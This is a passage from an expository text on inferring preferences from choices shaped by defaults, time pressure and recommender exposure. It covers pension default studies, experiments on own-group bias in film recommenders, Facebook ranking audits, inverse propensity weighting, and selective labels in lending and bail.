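n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/δ² ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

To detect a difference of 2 percentage points around 50%, the experiment needs 16 × 0.25/0.02² = 10,000 people per arm. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 40,000 per arm. The default in the pension data had an effect of almost 37 points, so about 26 people per arm would have been enough to detect it.

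These sample sizes are in people, not clicks, because a thousand clicks by one viewer are not independent evidence. Each group that an engineer wants to study separately needs this many people, so detecting a 2-point difference in each of 100 groups would take a million people per arm.

A large context effect is easy to detect, but it makes people's preferences harder to estimate. If 10,000 people are assigned to each of two contexts, and 40% choose an option in one and 70% in the other, an estimated 57% of consistent choosers (people who would choose the same way in both contexts) prefer the option, with a margin of error of about 1 point. If the shares were 6% and 96%, only 10% of people would be consistent, and the margin would be about 3 points. The share of all people who prefer the option could then be anywhere from 6% to 96%, and a larger sample would not narrow that range.

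### Who follows a default

Whether people swayed by a default want the same things as other people depends partly on who they are. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (2025) reports a randomised survey experiment on this question in the Netherlands, where pension contributions are high and mandatory. Respondents could keep their contributions as they were, or suspend or double them for one, three or five years.

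Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share who chose it by 22 percentage points, and making a three-year doubling the default had an effect of the same size. These effects are large because few people chose either option without these defaults. *Heterogeneous default effects on retirement saving*, an earlier version of the paper, reports shares of less than 10%. Making no change the default added only 6 to 13 points to a share of about 60%.

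The two 22-point effects came from different people. The suspension default had the most effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, who arguably had good reason to save less. The doubling default had the most effect on people who were patient, people who did not procrastinate and, above all, people who were impulsive. Being easy to sway is therefore not a fixed trait. An estimate of how many people are consistent applies only to the frames tested, and a platform cannot assume that users who follow one default would follow another.

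The Dutch defaults also changed savings in both directions, so frame monotonicity fails for the amount saved. A default of doubling for three years raises the savings of someone who would otherwise have changed nothing, but lowers those of someone who would otherwise have doubled for five.

This also happened in the American company. Automatic enrolment led people who would have saved nothing to save 3% of their pay. Madrian and Shea estimate that it also left about 12% of employees at 3% who would otherwise have joined at a different, usually higher, rate. The same data can therefore satisfy frame monotonicity for whether people enrol but violate it for how much they save.

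### Biases that every context shares

Randomising the default corrects only for the default's effect on choices. If employees undervalue their retirement, some will stay out of the savings plan whether enrolment is opt-in or opt-out. An analyst applying the consistency principle would then treat their impatience as a preference for not saving.

Goldin and Reck suggest randomising the other influence too. For example, an experimenter could ask some people to choose between a smaller payment today and a larger one next month, and others to choose between the same payments, each delayed by a year. The difference between the two groups' choices would show how much the prospect of immediate payment affects them. But an experimenter can only do this for a bias they already suspect.

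### When the default is advice

If a new employee takes automatic enrolment as advice from her employer, the default changes what she thinks is good for her, so it is not purely a frame.

Madrian and Shea found evidence of this in the investments of employees hired before the change, whom the company never enrolled automatically. Those who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to put all their money into the fund that was the default for new colleagues. Inertia cannot explain this, because these employees had no default and had to choose a fund themselves.

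Goldin and Reck reply that employees who had not been subject to automatic enrolment did not move their contributions to the default rate of 3%, as they would have if they had taken it as advice. Both findings can be true, since people may want guidance about funds but not about how much of their pay to contribute. Neither finding directly settles whether people took the default as advice about whether to enrol at all, which is the decision Goldin and Reck's estimate concerns.

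Later experiments support the idea that people treat defaults as messages. In laboratory experiments, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025, *Communicating through Defaults*) found that defaults contained more information when the people setting them and the people choosing had similar interests. How readily people accepted a default depended on this similarity and on how good their own information was. They were also more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. In a representative survey, consumers commonly thought companies set defaults strategically.

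Recommendations are harder still to classify. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (2025) treats recommendation displays and best-seller banners as frames, but notes that consumers may interpret them as relevant to their preferences. A reader who picks a novel because of a "recommended for you" label may be following a useful tip. If an analyst treats the label as only a frame, the formula classes her as swayed even if her choice was sensible.

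### People without a prior preference

In Goldin and Reck's notation, every person has a preferred option, though the frame may stop her from choosing it. Some people may have no preference until somebody asks them, a possibility Goldin and Reck trace to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. Madrian and Shea mention the endowment effect, in which people value something more once they own it. Automatic enrolment could make employees value a pension account they would not otherwise have missed.

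An analyst who takes this view of the swayed people can stop at the estimate for consistent choosers. Goldin and Reck compare this case to a referendum in which the wording of the question sways some voters. Averaging the results of two opposite wordings would move the outcome towards 50%, which could defeat a proposal that needs a two-thirds majority, while counting only the consistent voters avoids this problem.

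### Leaving the conflict unresolved

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a stricter approach that does not require guessing people's hidden preferences. Roughly, option A is better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when A is available, whatever the default, the order of the options or the time of the decision. If she chooses A under one default and B under another, the analyst does not rank them, and Bernheim and Rangel advise analysts to "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

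Applied to the pension data under Goldin and Reck's assumptions, this approach would rank enrolment above non-enrolment for 49.1% of employees and below it for 14.1%. It would not rank the two for the remaining 36.8%, so it could not establish that most employees are better off enrolled.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that the resulting rankings never run in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. They also prove that no other rule consistent with every choice can rank more pairs of options. The analyst may leave out choices people made while confused or manipulated, but should give reasons.

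One of Bernheim and Rangel's examples resembles browsing a large catalogue. A shopper picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing may be her best option, because she chose it from the full range, or the jam may be best, because she chose it whenever the decision was simple. They consider both answers defensible, since her choices alone cannot show which is right.

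Goldin and Reck raise two objections to the approach. It requires knowing how each person would choose in every context, but most data sets record each person's choice in only one. It also provides no guidance about the people whose behaviour depends on the context, who are the people a change of default affects.

Large platforms could partly meet the first objection by varying autoplay from night to night for the same viewer. But the order of the settings could influence her, and her wishes may change between nights. The second objection remains even with perfect data. If viewers follow whichever autoplay setting they get, a service that has to choose one for them needs other evidence, such as what they say when asked.

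## How the choice context changes the trained algorithm

Goldin and Reck's formulas correct an estimate of what people prefer, but they do not measure how much the choice context affects an algorithm trained on uncorrected choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) measured this effect experimentally in *Automating Automaticity*. They randomly assigned people to choose films either in a hurry or with plenty of time, so that each group served as a control for the other. They then trained one algorithm on each group's choices and compared the resulting rankings. One of the researchers, Sendhil Mullainathan, also co-wrote *The Inversion Problem* and *Human bias in algorithm design*, so he was testing an argument he had helped to develop.

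The experiments concern people's tendency to favour others like themselves. Psychologists have often found more prejudice in snap decisions than in slow ones. If that is right, an algorithm trained on snap decisions should learn more prejudice than its users would endorse on reflection.

### Films recommended by strangers

Participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, chose four films from a set of 42. They saw three at a time and could load more. Each film came with a real review under a name, such as "Amanda A. recommends", and participants could click to read the full text. They then received a link to watch one of their chosen films, and 72% clicked it.

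The researchers randomly assigned the films names that signal race and gender, so the same film could appear with the name Meredith H. for one participant and Jamal F. for another. A name counted as own-group if it matched the participant's race or gender. If people chose a film more often when it appeared with an own-group name, the film's quality could not be the reason.

The researchers also randomised time pressure. They gave rushed participants five minutes, told them this was not much, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They gave the others 15 minutes, told them this was plenty, and showed them a slower clock.

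The 981 participants in Experiment 1 had roughly the racial make-up of the United States. They were more likely to choose a film if the name was from their own group, by 3.1 percentage points when rushed and 1.4 points when not. They chose about 18% of the films with other names. Experiment 2 had 753 participants, all white men, which made the groups easier to define. Their favouritism was 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 points when not, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero.

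### Two algorithms, one set of test users

For each experiment, Agan and colleagues trained two random forests, models that combine many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether a film belongs to the person's favourite genre. The researchers trained one forest on data from 70% of the rushed participants and the other on 70% of the unrushed ones. Both forests used the same ten inputs, including the film's rating, the participant's age and education, and the race and gender of participant and recommender.

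The researchers then pooled the remaining 30% of each group and had both forests rank films for everyone in this pool. Because the people were the same, any difference between the rankings had to come from the training.

The table shows how strongly people and algorithms favoured own-group names. Favouritism is measured in percentage points in the chance of choosing a film for people, and in ranking places for algorithms. The figures come from the paper's regressions, where unrushed favouritism in Experiment 1 is 0.9 points, not the 1.4 given in the text.

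| | Rushed | Unrushed | Effect of rushing (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, people | 3.0 points | 0.9 points | 2.1 (± 2.0) |
| Experiment 1, algorithms | 2.7 places | 1.0 place | 1.7 (± 0.9) |
| Experiment 2, people | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | −0.3 (± 2.4) |
| Experiment 2, algorithms | 3.3 places | 1.9 places | 1.4 (± 1.2) |

In Experiment 1, rushing made both the people and the algorithm favour own-group names more, as the theory predicts. In Experiment 2, rushing had this effect only on the algorithm.

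### What the hurry did to people

The evidence that rushing increases favouritism in people is weak. If the effect was the same in both experiments, the best combined estimate is about 1.1 points, plus or minus 1.5, so it could be zero.

The rushed and unrushed conditions may have been too similar to show much of an effect. In Experiment 1, rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average and unrushed ones took 5.7, so most of the extra time went unused. People scrolling through a social network decide far faster than either group.

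Experiment 2 also had few out-group films to compare. A white man shares his race or gender with everyone except non-white women, so 85% of the films participants saw had own-group names.

Even if the effect is real, it may not be prejudice. Film tastes differ somewhat by race and gender, so people may use a name to guess whether a recommender shares their taste. Agan and colleagues reply that the name would then also matter to people who aren't rushed, but those people have time to read the reviews, which contain better clues. One rushed participant complained that the timer was "too fast to be able to read any of the recommendations".

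Under either explanation, an algorithm trained on the rushed choices would learn to rely on names more than the same people would if they had time to read. The explanations differ on whether the rushed participants acted against their own wishes or made sensible use of the little they had read.

### How a ranking enlarges a small bias

Agan and colleagues start from a formal model in which a person gets utility u from an item, and the chance of a click is

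P(click) = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ), where v = u × (1 − b × g)

Here g is 1 for out-group items and 0 for own-group items, and b is the strength of the bias, which is greater when people choose quickly. An algorithm that ranks items by clicks will therefore rank out-group items lower than their utility warrants, and lower still if its data come from quick choices.

The formula fails for items that people click less than half the time. For these items, u is negative, so multiplying it by 1 − b moves it closer to zero, and the bias makes clicks on out-group items more likely. Participants in the experiments chose fewer than a fifth of the films they saw, so u would usually be negative. Subtracting a fixed penalty for out-group items would avoid the problem.

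The argument about ranking uses a simpler formula that does not have this flaw. Let an item's click rate be

c = α + δ × own + x + z

where own is 1 for own-group items and 0 for others, δ is the small advantage they get, x is the part of the item's appeal that the algorithm can predict from its inputs, and z is everything else. The algorithm cannot predict z, so it ranks items by α + δ × own + x, the average for similar items. The advantage δ is as large as before, but there is less other variation to outweigh it.

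In the paper's simulation, δ is 0.01, and x and z have standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.05. In a random pair of one own-group and one out-group item, the own-group item has the higher click rate about 56% of the time but the higher predicted click rate about 76% of the time.

Ranking can also magnify a small own-group advantage, because it uses only the order of the predictions and not the distance between them. Suppose an algorithm had only the recommenders' names to rank 42 films by, and half of the names were own-group. Any advantage for own-group names, however small, would put all 21 of their films at the top, an average of 21 places above the others.

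A given bias therefore has less effect on the ranking when the algorithm has more information about people's tastes, because x then varies more. Commercial recommenders have far more inputs than these forests, so the gaps in the experiments are a poor guide to the gaps on a real platform. But extra inputs can also let an algorithm infer race and gender even if engineers leave both out.

Averaging can also spread a bias. If some users avoid some out-group posts, an algorithm that pools data across users and posts may rank similar posts lower for everyone.

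### How far Experiment 2 supports this account

Agan and colleagues cite Experiment 2 as a case in which an algorithm reveals a bias too small to detect in the raw choices. This could explain why both forests favoured own-group names. It does not explain why the forest trained on rushed choices favoured them more, because rushed participants showed slightly less favouritism than unrushed ones, and averaging can enlarge a difference but not reverse it.

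One possible explanation is that people in a hurry follow their usual tastes less closely. The predictable part x would then vary less in the rushed data, so the same small advantage would move own-group films further up the list. In that case the choice context would have changed the algorithm without making anyone more biased.

The result could also be due to chance. If rushed participants in the training data happened to choose a few more own-group films, the forest would learn that accident as a pattern and apply it to every test user. The margins for the algorithms in the table do not account for this, because they come from regressions on the finished rankings and leave out how much the forests would have changed with a different sample of participants.

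The simulation has the same weakness. Agan and colleagues test whether own-group and out-group items differ, first in simulated clicks and then in a linear model's predictions of those clicks. The predictions reproduce the difference between the groups exactly, including any part due to chance, but leave out most of the scatter that indicates how large that part might be. With 100 items, the average p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference) therefore falls from 0.37 for clicks to 0.08 for predictions, without any gain in precision. If δ were zero, the test on predictions would still be significant in about 70% of samples, instead of the intended 5%.

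The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute repeats in its summary of the study that the bias was more detectable in the algorithm than in people's responses. Some of that extra detectability is probably spurious. A better test would be to shuffle the labels "rushed" and "unrushed" among the participants many times, retrain both forests each time, and count how often the gap between them reached 1.4 places.

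Experiment 1 is stronger evidence because the people and the algorithms in it differed in the same direction. However, its ranking result has a wider margin of error than the table suggests.

### The experiments registered in 2025

Larger samples would show more clearly whether hurry changes people's choices. In a registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned two new comparisons of rushed and unrushed choice, each with 1,600 white men picking five films. The rushed group would have five minutes in one comparison and one minute in the other, because the researchers did not know how much time pressure makes people choose automatically. They also planned to examine how each algorithm would rank the films.

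The researchers scheduled the experiment for July 2025, but the registry entry contains no results. Diag Davenport's publication list on EconPapers, updated in April 2026, includes only the 2023 working paper.

According to the plan, each comparison could detect an effect of 2.1 points, the size of the effect in Experiment 1. If the true effect is closer to the combined estimate of 1.1 points, each comparison would probably not detect it. The comparison for the one-minute condition is more likely to detect an effect if more pressure produces a larger one.

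### Choosing from the algorithm's list

Experiment 3 tested what happens when people choose from a biased ranking. Another 757 white men chose films in the rushed condition. Half saw the films in random order, and half saw them ranked by the rushed forest from Experiment 2. That forest put own-group films 8.3 places above the others, about the same boost it gave films in a participant's favourite genre.

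When the films were in random order, participants were 0.9 points more likely to choose own-group films. When the algorithm ordered the films, the difference was 3.6 points in the paper's text, or 4.3 in its regression table. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty" because the algorithm makes people less likely to see out-group items, and people are less likely to choose the ones they see. Part of the increase may reflect position, since people tend to pick from the top of a list.

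The instructions also differed. The researchers told only the second group that an algorithm had ranked the films by how much they would like them, which may have encouraged them to trust the order. The size of the boost is also hard to explain, because the same forest had put own-group films only 3.3 places higher for the test users in Experiment 2. The mix of names may have contributed, since about half were male in Experiment 3, compared with two thirds before.

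### Two Facebook algorithms

Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a real platform by comparing two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed orders posts, including those by a user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, respondents said they deliberated more about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations on an index of several questions, and 0.53 on whether they considered the decision carefully. The theory therefore predicts more own-group bias in News Feed than in People You May Know.

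The researchers interviewed 662 American users over Zoom in 2020. Each user shared their screen, looked at the first 60 posts in their feed, and rated how much they wanted to see each one posted by a person, on a scale from 1 to 7. The interviewer noted each poster's apparent race. Users did not know that the study was about race, and when the researchers asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned race.

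News Feed placed posts by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than other posts with the same rating, with a margin of 0.4. By comparison, a rating one standard deviation higher raised a post by 1.7 places. Users rated own-group and out-group posts almost equally.

In People You May Know, which the researchers checked with 436 of the users, own-group suggestions ranked 0.24 places lower, not a statistically significant difference. A study of about 200 users in India, which looked at religion instead of race, had similar results. News Feed ranked own-group posts 1.11 places higher, while the gap in People You May Know was about a fifth of a place.

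These audits are good evidence that News Feed favoured own-group posts beyond what users said they wanted, but much weaker evidence that automatic behaviour was the reason, because nobody randomly assigned whether the training data came from automatic or deliberate behaviour. Davenport (2022) calls the comparison "obviously not a perfectly controlled experiment" in *Essays on Imperfect Humans and Imperfect Algorithms*, which contains an earlier version of the study.

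News Feed can draw on the past contact between two friends, but people who are not yet friends may have no such history on Facebook. If users interact most with their closest friends, and those friends are more often of their own race, News Feed could favour own-group posts even if users considered every click carefully. Agan and colleagues partly checked this by separating out family members, and the gap for everyone else was still 1.16 places. This check doesn't cover close friends who are not relatives, but the researchers could extend it to them because users said in the same interviews how well they knew each poster.

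The audits also used different measures for the two algorithms. Users said how much they wanted to see a News Feed post, but for People You May Know they said only how familiar the suggested person was. Someone can recognise a former colleague without wanting him as a friend, so the second audit cannot show whether the suggestions matched what users wanted.

Agan and colleagues also looked for the double penalty on Facebook. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in their feeds, and 59.9% of those they had recently reacted to or commented on. However, the 50.5% appears to include posts by companies in the total. The study's data imply that own-group posts made up about 63% of the posts by people in the first ten places. If the 59.9% covers only posts by people, users' own behaviour added nothing to the algorithm's bias.

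### Using one behaviour to correct another

Comparing quick actions with slower ones, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest, could also help correct rankings. TikTok, for example, has ranked videos by a weighted average of predicted likes, comments and viewing time. Agan and colleagues propose that if one kind of video does much better on viewing time than on comments, the platform extrapolate from the difference and rank such videos lower.

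The extrapolation depends on how automatic each behaviour is. In the text's figures for Experiment 1, favouritism was 3.1 points when people were rushed and 1.4 when they were not. Suppose favouritism equals the amount people would show after full deliberation, plus an amount proportional to how automatic their choices are. If unrushed choices are half as automatic as rushed ones, removing the remaining automaticity would lower favouritism by another 1.7 points, to about zero. If unrushed choices are already fully deliberate, the 1.4 points reflect what people want, and a platform that removed them would override its users.

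The choices are the same in both cases. Agan and colleagues suggest measuring automaticity with questionnaires like the one about Facebook. The answers can show that people comment more deliberately than they scroll, but not how far commenting is from full deliberation.

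## When the recommender decides which behaviour is observed

The film experiments randomly assigned which name appeared beside which film. On a commercial platform, the recommender selects what each person sees based on predictions of what that person will click. People can respond only to what they see, so the platform's records depend on those predictions as well as on people's tastes.

The logging policy is the rule that chose what a platform showed people while it recorded its data. It selects and orders the items, and both choices confound the data. Someone who likes cookery will see more cookery videos and is also more likely to click on them, so the click rates of those videos partly reflect the audience that the policy chose. Items near the top of a page get more clicks than they would lower down, an effect known as position bias. The platform has no record of how people would respond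 to items that the policy never shows. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) points out that a missing click does not necessarily mean that a person dislikes an item, because she may never have known it was there.

Unlike most people who study behaviour from records, platforms control who sees what, so they can record the probability of each decision or randomise some decisions. Analysts who have those probabilities can correct much of the distortion.

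### Correcting for position

Suppose a page has a top slot, which people look at 80% of the time, and a low slot, which they look at 20% of the time. Of the people who look at item A, 20% click on it, and of those who look at item B, 30% do. The logging policy puts A in the top slot 900 times and in the low slot 100 times, and does the reverse with B.

| | Top slot: showings | Looks | Clicks | Low slot: showings | Looks | Clicks | Raw click rate |
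|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 720 | 144 | 100 | 20 | 4 | 14.8% |
| B | 100 | 80 | 24 | 900 | 180 | 54 | 7.8% |

People who look at both items like B better, but A's raw click rate is almost twice as high. A model trained on the raw rates would keep A at the top. Showing each item a million times would produce the same two rates with smaller margins of error.

The correction gives more weight to clicks in places where people seldom look. Let r be 1 if a person would click on the item on seeing it, and 0 if she would not. Let o be 1 if she looks at it and 0 if she doesn't, and let p be the probability that she looks at that slot. The log contains a click only if both r and o are 1, so it records o × r. If looking depends only on the slot, o is equal to p on average, and dividing by p recovers r:

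average of (o × r)/p = (p × r)/p = r

A click in the low slot therefore counts as 1/0.2 = 5 clicks, because for every person who looked there, four others on average did not. A click in the top slot counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted totals are:

A: 144 × 1.25 + 4 × 5 = 200 clicks in 1,000 showings, or 20%

B: 24 × 1.25 + 54 × 5 = 300 clicks in 1,000 showings, or 30%

Statisticians call p a propensity, and the method inverse propensity weighting. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) used it to train search engines. The study took search results that human judges had already rated and simulated clicks on them, assuming that users always look at the first result and look at the tenth 10% of the time. About a third of the clicks were on irrelevant results. As the amount of data grew, a ranker trained on weighted clicks kept improving and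 approached the quality of one trained on all the judges' ratings, while a ranker trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved.

The corrected figure is still a click rate. If B has a sensational thumbnail that people regret clicking on, weighting makes B's advantage in clicks more visible and moves B up the page.

### Correcting for who sees an item

The 20% and 30% describe the people the policy showed each item to, and those people may be unusual. The same arithmetic can correct for this. Suppose 1,000 visitors to a site like cooking and 1,000 don't, and the logging policy shows a cookery video to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Suppose also that everyone looks at what the site shows them, and that the video gets clicks from half of the visitors who see it in the first group and a tenth of those who see it in the second.

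The log then contains 450 clicks by cooks and 10 by other people in 1,000 showings, a raw click rate of 46%. Dividing each group's clicks by its probability of seeing the video gives 450/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 600 clicks, so 30% of the 2,000 visitors would click if everyone saw the video. To correct for position as well, the platform multiplies the probability of showing an item in a slot by the probability that someone looks there.

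In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) compare showing somebody a film to giving a patient a drug, because in both cases the analyst wants to know what would happen if other people received it. They showed that ignoring those other people can make a bad model look better than a good one. They filled in the missing entries in a table of real film ratings, then revealed 5% of the completed table. The revealed ratings were mostly high, because people tend to watch and rate films they expect to like.

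One experiment compared two sets of predicted film ratings. The first set gave five stars to some one-star films, and the second gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The first was worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. But on the revealed ratings alone, the first set's error appeared to be only 0.011, against 0.173 for the second, because most of the films the first set got wrong were missing from the data. Weighting each revealed rating by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that it would be revealed, brought both error estimates back to their true values.

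### Where the probabilities come from

A platform has to estimate how often people look at each position because its logs record only clicks. Comparing click rates across positions is misleading, since the better items are usually at the top. Joachims and colleagues propose swapping items between positions at random. In the example above, A gets clicks in 16% of its showings in the top slot and 4% in the low slot. If A's slot was chosen at random, the same kinds of people saw it in both, so the fourfold difference must come from the slots.

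The engineer cannot tell from this whether the viewing probabilities are 80% and 20% or 40% and 10%, but the 4-to-1 ratio is enough to rank the items. If a click in the top slot counts as 1 and a click in the low slot as 4, A scores 16% and B 24%, which are the click rates each would have if it were always in the top slot.

Joachims and colleagues tried this on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. They used the probabilities estimated from these swaps to weight 21 days of ordinary clicks, then trained a new ranker on the weighted clicks. To compare two rankers, they mixed the results of both into one list and checked which ranker's results people clicked more often. The new ranker beat the engine's hand-tuned one on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a ranker trained on the same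 clicks without weights, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

*Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) finds that deliberately swapping items' positions uses data inefficiently, and proposes a method that does not need swaps. Platforms' logs often already contain something close to them. If a platform randomly assigned visitors to two rankers that put the same article in different positions, comparing the article's click rates in those positions provides the same information as a swap.

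A platform can learn how people respond to items the policy would not normally show them by choosing items at random for a small share of its traffic. Every eligible item then has the same known probability of being shown, so an analyst who uses only that traffic does not need weights to correct for who saw what.

Bandit algorithms make such exploration part of their normal operation. They mostly show what has done best so far, but sometimes try something else. The simplest kind shows a random item with probability ε and its current favourite the rest of the time. With a number K of items to choose from, the probabilities are:

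favourite: 1 − ε + ε/K

any other item: ε/K

With ten items and ε = 0.05, the favourite appears 95.5% of the time and each of the others 0.5% of the time. A more refined method, Thompson sampling, shows each item with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. New items get more chances than items that have repeatedly failed. These probabilities change as the algorithm learns, so the platform needs to record them each time it shows an item.

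### How weighting fails

Weighting cannot help if the recommender has zero probability of showing an item to some group. Suppose the site never shows the cookery video to people who don't cook. The data then contain no clicks from them to weight, and the share who would click if shown the video could be anything from 0% to 100%. This is another failure of identification, and data from more visitors would not fix it. A recommender that always shows each kind of person the item it ranks highest for them has this problem with every other item.

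When an item has a very small probability of being shown, its click rate can be estimated, but only imprecisely. At the bandit's 0.5%, an item appears about 500 times in 100,000 visits. If 5% of people click on it, the log has 25 clicks, each counted as 200. The estimate is 5%, with a margin of about 2 points because it is based on only 500 showings. In the two-slot example, the margin is about 7 points for B's corrected rate and less than 2 for its raw rate, because the correction counts most of B's clicks five times.

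When data are scarce, the raw rate can be a better guide than the weighted one because its error may be smaller, even though it is biased. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the unweighted ranker did better on small data sets. One compromise is clipping, which sets a minimum for the probabilities. If the minimum is 0.05, no click can count for more than 20. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. Schnabel and colleagues tested another compromise, which divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of people.

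The estimated probabilities can also be wrong. Suppose the engineer believes that people look at the low slot 40% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. A's corrected rate is then 19% and B's is 16.5%, so A still wrongly ranks above B, although the gap is smaller than in the raw data. An estimate of 30% would have been close enough to put B first. If the engineer instead believes that people look only 10% of the time, B's corrected rate is 57%, and B would rank above a third item that 40% of people click when they see it.

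In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating a small probability that someone looks at a result did little harm and still worked better than ignoring position, while underestimating it could do real damage. Their live test ran some risk of underestimating, because they smoothed the results of the swaps by blending them with the ordinary click rates at each position. Those rates fall towards the bottom of the page partly because the results there are worse, so they understate how often people look there.

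Joachims and colleagues' simple model assumes that position affects only whether people look at a result. But people may also trust a result more because it is at the top. The researchers suggest letting the chance of a click after a look depend on position too, though estimating this would require more data.

Exploration also tends to lose clicks, because random items are usually worse than the ones they replace. Suppose people click on the bandit's favourite 10% of the time and on the other nine items 4% of the time. Showing a random item in 5% of visits lowers the overall click rate by 0.05 × 0.9 × 6 = 0.27 points, which is 2.7% of all clicks. For comparison, the new YouTube model described earlier raised views of long videos by 0.80%. Joachims and colleagues preferred swaps to fully random pages because of this loss, and ran them only long enough to estimate the probabilities.

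Weighting can correct for who responded, but not for influences on the responses themselves. Adomavicius and colleagues review experiments in which researchers raised or lowered the predicted rating that a site displayed. People who saw a higher prediction gave the item a higher rating after trying it. A platform that trains on those ratings learns partly from its own predictions, and no weight for exposure removes the effect. Exposure may even influence how well people know their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) presents an economic model in which people learn their tastes more slowly when bundles are built around already popular goods.

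### When only some people have outcomes

Decisions about people can leave the same gap in the data. A bank only learns whether applicants repay if it lends to them, and a court only learns whether defendants return for trial if it releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. Three of them later co-wrote *The Inversion Problem*.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made small loans and wanted to compare an algorithm with its loan officers. He could check whether borrowers repaid the loans that the officers had approved and the algorithm would have refused, but he had no repayment data for applications that the officers had refused and the algorithm would have approved.

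Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants. An algorithm would approve 500 of those 600, of whom 50 defaulted, and 100 of the people the officers refused. The records don't show whether those 100 would have repaid, so the algorithm's default rate could be anywhere from 50/600, or about 8%, if all of them would, to 150/600, or 25%, if none would.

A platform knows the probabilities its own software uses, but nobody knows the probability that a given officer would have approved a given applicant. An analyst can estimate it from the application form, but officers may also rely on information the form leaves out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when decision-makers use such unrecorded information. To get a single answer, it assumes that the recorded information accounts for who was selected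 and that every kind of person had some minimum chance of selection.

The second assumption matters even when the records are complete. If judges always detain defendants with a certain history, there are no released defendants with that history to compare with those detained. De-Arteaga (2018) warns that standard corrections for selection often fail in such cases, even if the data include everything the decision-maker knew.

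As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a judge may set bail that the defendant can't pay, so who goes free depends on wealth as well as on the judge's opinion of the risk. Anyone training a model on bail records has to decide how to handle the cases of defendants who stayed in jail. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, compare five ways of doing this with data from Pennsylvania. Nobody can tell from the court records which one is correct, because the records don't show what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

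Random assignment can answer part of the question without anyone having to grant loans or release defendants at random. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about trials that randomly assign whether a loan officer sees an algorithm's advice. Both groups of applicants then contain about the same number of people who would repay, so if officers with advice approve 30 more of these people, they must refuse about 30 fewer. The trial therefore shows whether the advice improves the officers' decisions, as long as the advice affects repayment only by changing who gets a loan.

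The trial cannot show exactly how the algorithm would perform alone, because some applicants the algorithm would approve get no loan in either group. It can narrow the range of possible results, because more lenient officers in one group make loans that stricter officers in the other would refuse, and the outcomes of those loans are observed. The same difficulty arises when a model makes the decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a setting in which the model's score determines whose outcomes it can learn from next.

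### Data sets with randomised exposure

To test a correction, researchers need to know how people respond to items that a recommender would not have chosen for them. A few public data sets contain such responses alongside ordinary ones.

| Data set | Ordinary data | Data from changed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 311,704 ratings of songs by 15,400 users | 54,000 ratings: 5,400 users rated 10 random songs each |
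| Coat | 6,960 ratings by 290 people, who chose which coats to look at | 4,640 ratings: the same people rated 16 random coats each |
| KuaiRec | 12.5 million records of 7,176 users watching short videos | 4.7 million records: 1,411 users saw nearly all of 3,327 videos |
| KuaiRand | 322 million ordinary recommendations to 27,285 users | 1.2 million showings of random videos to the same users |

Schnabel and colleagues created the Coat dataset by asking crowd workers to find the coat they most wanted in a simulated online shop. They trained models on the ordinary ratings in Coat and Yahoo! R3 and tested them on ratings of randomly chosen items. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99 for songs and from 1.20 to 1.09 for coats.

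The large gain for songs came partly from information that the unweighted model did not have. Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5% of the random ratings to estimate the propensities, and these showed how common low ratings are when people do not choose the songs. For coats, they estimated the propensities only from features of the people and the coats, and the error fell by 9%.

Later work on these data sets has produced similar results. In *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024), most of the correction methods tested on Coat, KuaiRec and a music data set predicted better than an uncorrected model. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) finds a large gap on Coat between a model's scores on ordinary test data and on a randomised benchmark. However, Coat has only 290 people, and neither Coat nor Yahoo! R3 records when people gave their ratings, so researchers can't use them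 to study how behaviour develops over time.

*KuaiRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese app for short videos. Gao and colleagues selected users who had already watched many of the same videos, then had the app show them the rest over 15 days. The result is a nearly complete table of who watched what and for how long. The exposure is not random, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing users and videos favours popular videos. But researchers can hide parts of the table and see how their conclusions change.

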